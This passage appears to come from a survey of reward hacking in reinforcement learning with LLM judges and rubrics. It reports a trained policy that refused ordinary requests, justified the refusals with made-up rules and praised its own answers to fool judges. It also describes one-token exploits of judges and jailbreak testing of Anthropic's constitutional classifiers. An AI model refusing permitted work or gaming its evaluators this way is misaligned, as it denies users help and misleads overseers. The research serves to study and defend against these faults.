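*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an audit of how often a language-model judge showed these faults when it worked without a rule-based check. The judge gave the right verdict on 95.3 per cent of ordinary responses, but it accepted 7.1 per cent of plausible wrong responses, 15.1 per cent of responses with no final answer, and 21.2 per cent of responses that the researchers had built by probing it for weaknesses.

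Error rates of this size can make manipulation more rewarding than honest attempts on hard questions. Suppose that the judge accepts 95.3 per cent of correct answers and that the policy's honest mistakes resemble the audit's plausible ones. A policy that is right a fraction $p$ of the time then earns credit on about $0.953p + 0.071(1-p)$ of its honest attempts. This is less than the 0.212 for manipulation whenever $p$ is below about 16 per cent, so the optimiser would favour manipulation on such questions.

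### Judges that reason before they score

Letting a judge reason before it scores a response should reduce misreading, and reasoning judges do better on fixed benchmarks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with these judges also produces better policies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The researchers, at Meta and Yale University, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. Its written rules stressed precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and it scored each response with a whole number from 0 to 9.

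They used about 164,000 examples scored in this way to train smaller judges, starting from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, a step called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

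where $s$ is the gold judge's score and $\hat{s}$ the smaller judge's. A judge that is three points off earns 0.89, and one that gives no valid score earns −1. The reinforcement learning mostly taught the judges to finish their answers in the right format.

The judges then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward, but all of them ended with low gold scores. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, while a drift penalty did not prevent the decline. With distilled reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on held-out responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

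| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

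Among the five judges, agreement did not predict how highly the gold judge rated the resulting policies. The judge with the lowest agreement produced highly rated policies, and the one with the highest agreement did not. The length of the reasoning mattered more. When Liu and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter judge from short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982, policies trained with it hacked the reward more severely than those trained with a medium-effort judge.

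### High scores for bad responses

The results so far favour reasoning judges, but the researchers found a problem when they read the outputs of one successful policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with a made-up rule, and add text vouching for its own response. It did this consistently across the roughly 100 examples they inspected. In one case, it refused to write an essay, and the gold judge gave the refusal a high score.

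The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies learned effective tricks late in training. The early rise may have been real improvement. Human ratings of the policies at step 500, for example, could settle whether it was.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. It scored 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses, used similar methods and scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts. Policies that started from Qwen models did not match the first policy's performance on this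 benchmark.

So the reasoning judges did not prevent reward hacking. A non-reasoning judge had faults that the gold judge did not share, so the gold score exposed them. The distilled judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and probably took on its faults too, so a policy that exploited a shared fault raised both scores. In Afrin and Shihab's notation, the policy had moved from exploiting $u$, the judge's own error, to exploiting $c$, the error it shares with its evaluator. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake, so part of the fault must be common to strong language models.

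This weakens a good deal of other evidence, because gold-judge experiments assume the policy can't deceive the gold judge. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to fail for policies that can manipulate the judge. Here an 8-billion-parameter policy manipulated a 120-billion-parameter gold judge, and the score that should have revealed the problem went up.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

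Better instructions do not always stop policies from manipulating a judge. In a preliminary study by Liu and colleagues, policies tried to manipulate the judge, so the researchers added a rule and formatting safeguards to its prompt. The policies in the main study found a way past these. The researchers then rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the new trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

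*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes a more successful fix. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which led the language-model judge to accept bad results. The paper reports that adding one general check on style stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments. The judge had a known correct action to compare with, and the exploit looked nothing like it. A refusal with a reason attached is harder to rule out with a one-sentence rule because it is much closer to something a good assistant might write.

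Liu and colleagues conclude that more robust judges will probably need a "dynamic development setting", in which developers keep strengthening the judge through adversarial training, updated prompts and rubrics, and ensembles. They kept each judge fixed while a policy trained against it and found that these judges failed, but they did not test their recommendation to keep updating the judge.

Their findings suggest that updating the small judge during training with new labels from the gold judge would have reinforced the trick, because the gold judge would have scored the refusals highly. Updating would also add to the already high compute requirements. In these experiments, a reasoning judge needed as many computing nodes as the policy's training, for about 120 hours.

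### Retraining a judge on its failures

When new instructions don't help, developers can retrain the judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had to decide whether each response agreed with a reference answer. It accepted stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, so the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

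The researchers then tried ten empty responses of this kind, some of them a single punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 66.8 per cent, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4 per cent. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's rate to 50.9 per cent, but raised the rate of the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a great deal in mathematics, where the reference answer is usually enough to judge a response, but much less on open-ended questions.

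To fix this problem, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically restates the task. They labelled all these sentences wrong without grading them individually, and such a label is mistaken only when the sentence already gives the answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all 180,000 examples and called it Master-RM.

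| Judge (7 billion parameters) | Empty responses accepted, on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, with the 20,000 hard cases added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. The hard cases helped with the rest, nearly all of it on one set of open-ended reasoning questions, where the average acceptance rate fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. A larger judge was not safer, since a 32-billion-parameter version trained on the same data still accepted 3.6 per cent on that set.

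The repair did little harm to ordinary judging. Master-RM agreed with human verdicts almost exactly as often as the judge fine-tuned without hard cases. It was slightly less accurate on a public benchmark for such judges (94.5 against 95.0 per cent) and more accurate on its harder version (84.4 against 82.5 per cent).

None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data. The repair generalised somewhat, to bare punctuation and to phrases in other languages, but most of the test responses are the same kind as the training examples. Although a failed policy prompted the work, the main experiments measure the judge's verdicts and not the behaviour of a policy trained on them. Similar weaknesses still appeared in 2026, when the judge audited in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* accepted some responses with no final answer.

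### Classifiers trained from a constitution

Anthropic has published results from repeatedly testing and repairing a related kind of judge, which guards a deployed model but isn't used to train it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help despite its safety training. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

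The constitution here lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as how to purify controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Other steps translate and paraphrase this material, rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. Each example gets its label from its category, so nobody has to grade examples one by one, and a change to the constitution produces a new training set.

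The researchers trained two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold.

In the first large test, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No one found a single strategy that got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype they were testing also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable.

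The most successful participants mainly exploited the automated grader that decided their payments, much as a policy hacks its reward. They replaced questions with more innocent ones, or elicited very long answers that earned points by volume.

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds, varied the training data more and used a smaller model. When it covered the same field as the prototype, the new version refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. They also tested a version whose constitution covered only chemical weapons on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the paper. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant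 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025, without changing the classifiers during that time. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. By the end, after about 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, four participants had done so, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The automated test, which gave a score of 4.4 per cent, did not measure this risk because it averaged over existing attacks, and a single new attack that works on every question is enough to defeat the classifiers. Anthropic points out that in real use it could have updated the classifiers as attacks appeared.

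### Another round of testing and redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks found in further testing. Some scattered a harmful request through innocent-looking material. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not read the prompt. The researchers' main repair was to replace the two classifiers, which examined prompt and answer separately, with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. The constitution still covered the same field.

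Reading both increased the system's computing time by half, so the later versions reduce it. In one, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger classifier. The final version screens with a linear probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations and takes very little computing time, and then averages the probe's score with the larger classifier's. An ensemble needs members that make different errors, and the probe's errors overlapped less with the larger classifier's than another external classifier's did.

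| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Computing cost relative to the first row | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one, which was not universal. The rate per attempt was roughly a quarter of the oldest system's, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the newest would still have at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15 per cent of the time by chance. The evidence for a lower rate is stronger when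 the three newer systems are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the same calculation gives just under 5 per cent.

The new classifiers clearly need less extra compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent before. The same summary claims an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but those two rates come from different constitutions and different samples of traffic. The table lists 0.073 per cent for the older design, so the like-for-like drop is closer to a third.

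The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside it found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system may be better, or the same experts may not have tested it yet.

These rounds are good evidence that repeated testing improves a judge. Each round exposed weaknesses that the previous tests had missed, and the researchers could repair them without making the system refuse more. But the most important repairs were often design changes, which a loop that only adds hard cases to the training data would not have produced.

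These results are not evidence about the values of the model behind the classifiers. In the 2025 test, 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Claude alone, and the classifiers blocked most of them without changing Claude.

The pressure on the classifiers also differed from the pressure on a training judge. People searched for prompts that would get past the classifiers, but the guarded model was not rewarded for helping them. A policy trained on the classifiers' scores would be rewarded for every output that got past them. The probe might be the most vulnerable, since it reads the model's own activations, which training can change.

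Sharma and colleagues tried fine-tuning the model itself on successful attacks. In preliminary experiments, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code, which was one reason they turned to classifiers.

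## Repairing task rubrics by attack and revision

A rubric is easier to repair than a reward model or a general constitution because a developer can work on one criterion at a time. The developer writes a response that should fail and has the verifier grade it. If the response passes, the developer rewrites the criterion and has the verifier grade the same response again. No model needs retraining between attempts, and each change affects one query instead of every conversation. Researchers have therefore measured the repair of rubrics more closely than that of other written standards.

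### False credit from the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their experiments to separate false credit from gaps in the rubric. A more accurate verifier can prevent false credit but cannot fix the gaps.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with gpt-oss-120b. On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three-model panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92 per cent in both fields. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training verifier had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

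With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in medicine about as much as the small one did.

A rising share of false credits doesn't prove that the policy gained more of them, because the share also rises when real improvements become rarer. If 39 of 100 new credits are false at first, and later 39 are false but only 21 are real, the share rises to 65 per cent with no increase in exploitation. The HealthBench scores are better evidence of harm. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

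Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits and grouped the explanations. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the response met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the verifier inferred something that wasn't in the response, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of types hardly differed between verifiers or fields, or between early and late training.

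In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested false credit more directly. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training, had GPT-5.5 delete the content that met a particular criterion, and had two judge models regrade the responses. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 per cent of them, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges kept 93 and 95 per cent of the credits, so removing the required content did lower the credit they gave, but by far too little. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marked the criterion as met.

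### Criteria that the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for missing criteria by comparing the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to its starting model. The panel of three models judged each pair of responses twice, with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't.

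On a seven-point scale, the judges working without a rubric rated the trained policy 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower overall. Its responses had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The overall decline was about twice as large after training with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker verifier, so a better verifier reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

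The content of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 500 rubrics with 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent, for the second. Writing more is an easy way to include more of the listed content, but each addition is another chance to be wrong. This explanation is plausible but rests on correlations. The researchers ran each configuration once and did not test rubrics with more criteria of the second kind.

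They also devised a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers would be without the rubric, and take the average difference per token:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big].$$

The difference is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the difference correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop training. But a developer cannot use it to find a criterion missing from the rubric. With gpt-oss-120b, the difference kept improving until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

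HealthBench has a similar limitation. About three quarters of the weight in its physician-written rubrics also goes to content that should be present, so a policy can score better on HealthBench for the same reason it scores better in training.

### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing and badly worded criteria in a rubric before any policy trains on the rubric. Its method, RubricArmor, handles each query separately.

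1. A language model writes an initial rubric from the query alone.
2. An attacker reads the query, the rubric and a record of earlier attempts. It writes a complete answer that is meant to meet every criterion while seriously failing the task, and it describes the failure.
3. The verifier grades the answer, which has to pass every criterion. If it fails one, the attacker can use the verifier's feedback to revise it.
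4. A quality judge reads the query, the answer and the alleged failure, but not the rubric. It decides whether the failure is real and whether it does substantial harm.
5. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the failure, consulting the record so that it doesn't undo earlier repairs.
6. The verifier grades the same answer with the revised rubric. The revision stands only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a review agent agrees that the change catches the failure and preserves the other valid criteria.

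The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. Write $s(y;\mathcal{R})$ for the share of criteria in rubric $\mathcal{R}$ that answer $y$ meets, which is also the reward in later training. A change from $\mathcal{R}$ to $\mathcal{R}'$ then requires

$$s(y;\mathcal{R}) = 1, \qquad q = 1, \qquad s(y;\mathcal{R}') < 1, \qquad b = 1,$$

where $q$ and $b$ are the yes-or-no verdicts of the quality judge and the review agent.

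In the researchers' example, the query asks for the capital of France, and the initial rubric checks only the name of the city. The attacker answers that the capital is Paris but places it in Asia. The verifier gives full marks because the rubric doesn't check location. The quality judge confirms the error, and the repair adds a criterion for location. If the rubric now has two criteria, the answer's reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

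The new criterion can penalize good answers if it is worded badly. Suppose it requires the answer to state that Paris is in Europe. The plain answer "Paris" then scores 0.5, the same as the answer with the error. If the criterion instead requires that the answer not place Paris outside Europe, the plain answer keeps its full reward. Both versions pass the verifier's test, since the attacker's answer fails either way. RubricArmor never regrades good answers after a repair, so it depends on the review agent to notice the difference by reading the criteria. An obvious safeguard would be to keep a few good answers for each query and grade them after every repair.

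An accepted repair can also leave the reward for a bad answer quite high. Rubrics on one benchmark averaged 4.66 equally weighted criteria after repair, so an answer that fails one criterion typically loses only about a fifth of its reward. That loss may be enough to discourage the bad answer when the policy also writes a better one to the same prompt, because training compares the two.

### What the repairs improved

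Yang and colleagues first tested whether the repaired rubrics rank pairs of responses correctly, using nine sets of labelled pairs from three benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini was the verifier, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled every other role. The repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher reward in 77.1 per cent of pairs, averaged over the nine sets, with ties counted as half right. The best alternative, ChasingTail, which refines rubrics by comparing good responses, reached 74.0 per cent.

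| Version | What the repair agent works from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | No repair | 70.1% |
| Adversarial aim only | A description of a possible failure, with no answer to show it | 71.7% |
| Constructed answers only | An answer that meets the rubric, with no deliberate failure | 72.8% |
| Full method | An answer with a deliberate failure that the quality judge confirmed | 77.1% |

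The full method gained 7.0 points, more than the partial versions' combined gain of 4.3. Describing a failure without demonstrating it reduced accuracy on one set of difficult chat comparisons from 74.7 to 69.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed failures can penalise good responses. But neither partial version used the quality judge, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the judge.

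Accuracy also rose unevenly, by 9 to 13 points on the four sets about knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but only 2 to 4 points on those about coding, chat and safety. Every criterion in a repaired rubric has to state the facts needed to apply it, so when a question has a definite answer, several rounds of repair amount to working out the answer and writing it into the rubric. A verifier with that information should grade better even if nobody was trying to exploit the original rubric. This benefit is different from closing loopholes, and it is less available for open-ended requests.

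Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the rubric. On JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks, repair raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1 to 73.6 per cent. The stronger GLM-5.1's first rubrics reached 85.4 per cent, and repair added only 0.9 points. A developer who can afford a better model to write the rubric may gain more by doing so than by repairing a weak model's rubric.

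Yang and colleagues also tested the repaired Gemini rubrics with five verifiers that had played no part in the repair, and all five did better than with the initial rubrics. On JudgeBench, they gained between 6.7 and 8.1 points, compared with 11.5 for GPT-4.1-mini, the verifier used in the repair loop. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the rubric itself, but some seems to come from wording that suits GPT-4.1-mini.

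### When the attacks stop succeeding

In tests with up to eight rounds, accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off. The number of criteria hardly changed, growing from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric on JudgeBench, so the repairs must have mainly rewritten or replaced criteria. More than half of the queries stopped early because three rounds passed without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues take the levelling off as evidence that the process converges. As with Adv-RM, though, an attacker can stop finding faults while some remain. The same model serves as attacker, quality judge and repair agent, so if it doesn't recognise a defect, the attacker won't exploit it and the quality judge won't accept it. The stopping rule also counts a round as unproductive if the attack succeeded but the loop rejected the repair. When accuracy levels off, the rubrics still misrank nearly a quarter of the pairs,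 though some of those mistakes must be the verifier's.

### Policies trained on repaired rubrics

The loop ends before policy training starts, and the rubrics are then fixed. Yang and colleagues repaired rubrics for 2,000 real user queries and used them to train three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They compared these with policies trained on rubrics from four other methods, using five scores from three general benchmarks. RubricArmor's policies came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, leading the best alternative by at most 1.6 points.

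The two exceptions were uncorrected scores for the 7-billion-parameter policy, on which ChasingTail narrowly won. RubricArmor led once the benchmarks adjusted for length and formatting, which suggests that its policies relied less on long, heavily formatted answers. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence against reward hacking. "Indirect" seems fair, because they did not track the gap between the training score and an independent score, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

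The evaluator was GPT-4.1, from the same family as the training verifier, and it had already been fooled by the refusing policy in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench not used in the repairs, RubricArmor had the highest average score for all three policy models. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, completeness rose from 13.6 to 18.4, more than with any other method. Accuracy rose from 21.4 to 23.8, less than with two of the alternatives. Mahmoud and colleagues saw completeness improve while other qualities declined, so it would be useful to add ratings by people who don't see the rubric.

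### Adding criteria at every training step

Other researchers use the policy's own responses to revise rubrics. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) start with human-written rubrics and add criteria during training. At every training step, a language model compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. It writes new criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight. These are added to the prompt's human-written rubric for that step only.

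Their argument for adding criteria uses a bound on how far the rubric can mislead the policy. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the true reward would push the policy's parameters $\theta$, $g_R$ the direction in which the rubric pushes them, and $w_I$ the weights of the criteria that the rubric lacks. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1 .$$

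Halving the total weight of the missing criteria halves the largest possible error. This bound assumes that the verifier grades correctly and that the rubric contains only true criteria. If the language model mistakes a bad habit for a strength and writes a criterion rewarding it, that criterion adds an error the bound does not include.

Rezaei and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter policy on the changing rubrics and another on the human-written rubrics alone. The first did up to 8 per cent better across public benchmarks and held-out prompts. The rubrics used to grade responses to the held-out prompts contained none of the added criteria, so the policy did not get credit there simply for meeting them.

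Comparing the policy with a control can reveal only habits that the two don't share. If the policy began praising its own answers many steps ago, the policy from the previous step will do so too, and comparing them may not reveal the habit. A comparison with the starting model would. Yet in these experiments the previous policy worked about as well as the starting model as a control, which may mean that most of the useful criteria described ordinary differences in quality rather than long-standing exploits.

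### Keeping the criteria that separate responses

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used changing rubrics in *DR Tulu* to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches for sources and writes long, cited answers. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes a set of criteria for each question, which stay in use throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the current responses to a question, along with what the agent found in its searches, and proposes more criteria. Some reward newly found information, while others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise.

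If every response gets the same score on an added criterion, the researchers drop it. They rank the remaining added criteria by the standard deviation of their scores and keep only a fixed number from the top. This limits the amount of grading and favours criteria the policy can learn from.

The same rule can remove a penalty because the penalty has worked. If none of eight responses copies its sources any more, they all score the same on the criterion against copying, so the rule removes that criterion. The policy can then start copying again without losing reward until GPT-4.1 detects it and writes a new criterion. The ranking also doesn't account for how serious a fault is. A criterion that one response in eight fails has a standard deviation of 0.33, while a trivial one that half of them fail has 0.5 and ranks higher. Criteria against rare but serious exploits would need protected places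 on the list, much as the Auditor's replay buffer preserves old exploits.

With the initial criteria alone, the agent's average score across benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. The widening is encouraging, because criteria that respond to the policy should matter more as the policy moves away from its starting point. But much of the benefit may come from new facts found through searches, and the comparison does not separate their effect from that of the penalties for bad habits.

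### Rewording criteria between stages

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric adjusts the weights and wording of a rubric's criteria but never adds or drops a requirement. The rubric stays fixed during each stage of training. After each stage, the method increases the weight of the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, by at most 20 per cent, and reduces the weight of the others. A language model can also propose clearer wording for a criterion that a response showed to be ambiguous, for example replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The new wording is adopted only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on 20 held-out cases by more than 2 percentage points and a separate review confirms that it still means the same thing.

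During training, MetaRubric also caps the credit for each criterion. The judge rates whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content at all, and whether the evidence supports it, and the lowest rating counts. These changes address false credit, but they cannot help with a quality that the rubric never mentions.

With a fixed rubric and ordinary training, Qwen3-4B scored 72.4 per cent on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions with known answers, and Gemma-e2b scored 51.6. MetaRubric raised these scores to 78.4 and 72.0. However, three other training algorithms also beat the ordinary one without changing the rubric. MetaRubric beat the best of them for each model by 1.8 points on Qwen3-4B, 1.2 on Gemma-e2b and 0.2 (one question out of 500) on Qwen3-8B.

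Freezing both the rubric's wording and weights is a more direct test. This reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 13.0 to about 9.9, below the 10.6 from ordinary training with a fixed rubric. The related Qwen3-VL-4B model also scored lower than with ordinary training on a test with dental X-rays (about 22.0 against 23.2). MetaRubric's other components therefore made scores slightly worse unless the rubric also adapted. This would be surprising if it were a stable effect, but it may be chance because each configuration was run only once.

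Fan and Yoon then trained a new policy using only the final rubric. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 13.0 for the full method, which suggests that the repairs had not simply made the rubric better. Fan and Yoon suggest that a rubric helps most when its emphasis matches the errors a policy is making at the time. RubricArmor's results show that a fixed, repaired rubric can still be useful. However, its repairs add facts and requirements, while MetaRubric's only clarify and reweight existing content.

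GPT-5.4-mini filled nearly every role in this process. It was the training judge, produced the new wording and served as the reference panel that approved it, so the panel probably makes many of the same errors as the judge.

### Changing the rubric when scores stop differing

The policy also stops learning from a rubric when it gives every response to a prompt the same score. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often this happened in a model that alternated on a fixed schedule between writing answers and learning to write rubrics. The share of prompts whose responses all received the same reward was 27 to 32 per cent for most of training and rose to 44 per cent by step 1,000.

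Their method, RACE, updates the rubric writer only when such ties persist. It first checks whether the responses themselves are nearly identical, in which case the rubric isn't at fault. If they aren't, it stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and later trains the rubric writer to separate them more clearly. RACE beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks the researchers tested.

Separating the scores more clearly can make an existing mistake worse, because the old rubric determines which response should score higher. Suppose the old rubric gave an exploit 0.82 and an honest answer 0.80. The rubric writer earns the maximum reward of 1 for a new rubric that scores them 0.9 and 0.7, and −1 for one that correctly scores them 0.7 and 0.9. RACE can therefore restore a training signal when scores have become nearly equal, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking without outside labels.

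### Anticipating exploits or waiting for them

Yang and colleagues object that rubrics revised during training address only what the policy has already done. A late repair may also fail to undo the damage, as happened in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the mix of false credits stayed stable during training, which is another reason to repair rubrics early. If the same few kinds of mistake occur throughout training, a developer doesn't need to wait for the policy's behavior to reveal them. More than a third of the false credits involved criteria that combined several requirements. RubricArmor requires each criterion to check only one thing, which should prevent many of those mistakes before training begins.

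A deliberate attack is also easier to judge than an exploit that a policy develops by itself. RubricArmor's attacker describes what is wrong with the answer, so the quality judge only has to confirm it. When a policy develops the exploit, the language model that writes new criteria has to find the flaw without a description, and may mistake it for a strength.

A flawed answer that passes every criterion shows that the rubric fails to penalise a defect, but not that training would push a policy towards it. Placing Paris in Asia gets no more reward than the correct answer, so training doesn't favour the error. RubricArmor's second example, a definition of convergence, is more dangerous. The initial criterion was so loose that a wrong explanation passed, so a policy that can't explain convergence properly would get full reward for the wrong version and could learn to repeat it. Waiting for the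 policy's own responses separates these cases automatically, because exploits that increase reward become more common during training.

RubricArmor's attacker also looks for one serious failure in each answer. The decline that Mahmoud and colleagues measured came from longer answers with more irrelevant and false claims. Many of these claims were probably too minor individually for the quality judge to count as substantial harm, and they became a serious problem only when the policy added them to almost every response. Comparing the policy with the starting model would reveal such a trend much sooner than attacking a single query.

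*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves random criteria out of each training step so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* restricts the information given to the verifier. Neither approach requires changing the rubric in every case.

RubricArmor's policy experiments compared it only with other fixed rubrics, and the studies of changing rubrics used control rubrics that nobody had attacked and repaired first. The published results therefore can't show which approach works better, or whether it is worth using both. A fair test would train the same policy four times: with the initial rubric, with a rubric repaired after attack, with a changing rubric, and with one that is repaired after attack and then allowed to change. People who had not seen the rubrics would rate responses at several points during training, because early and late repairs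 could lead to the same final score after very different amounts of damage.

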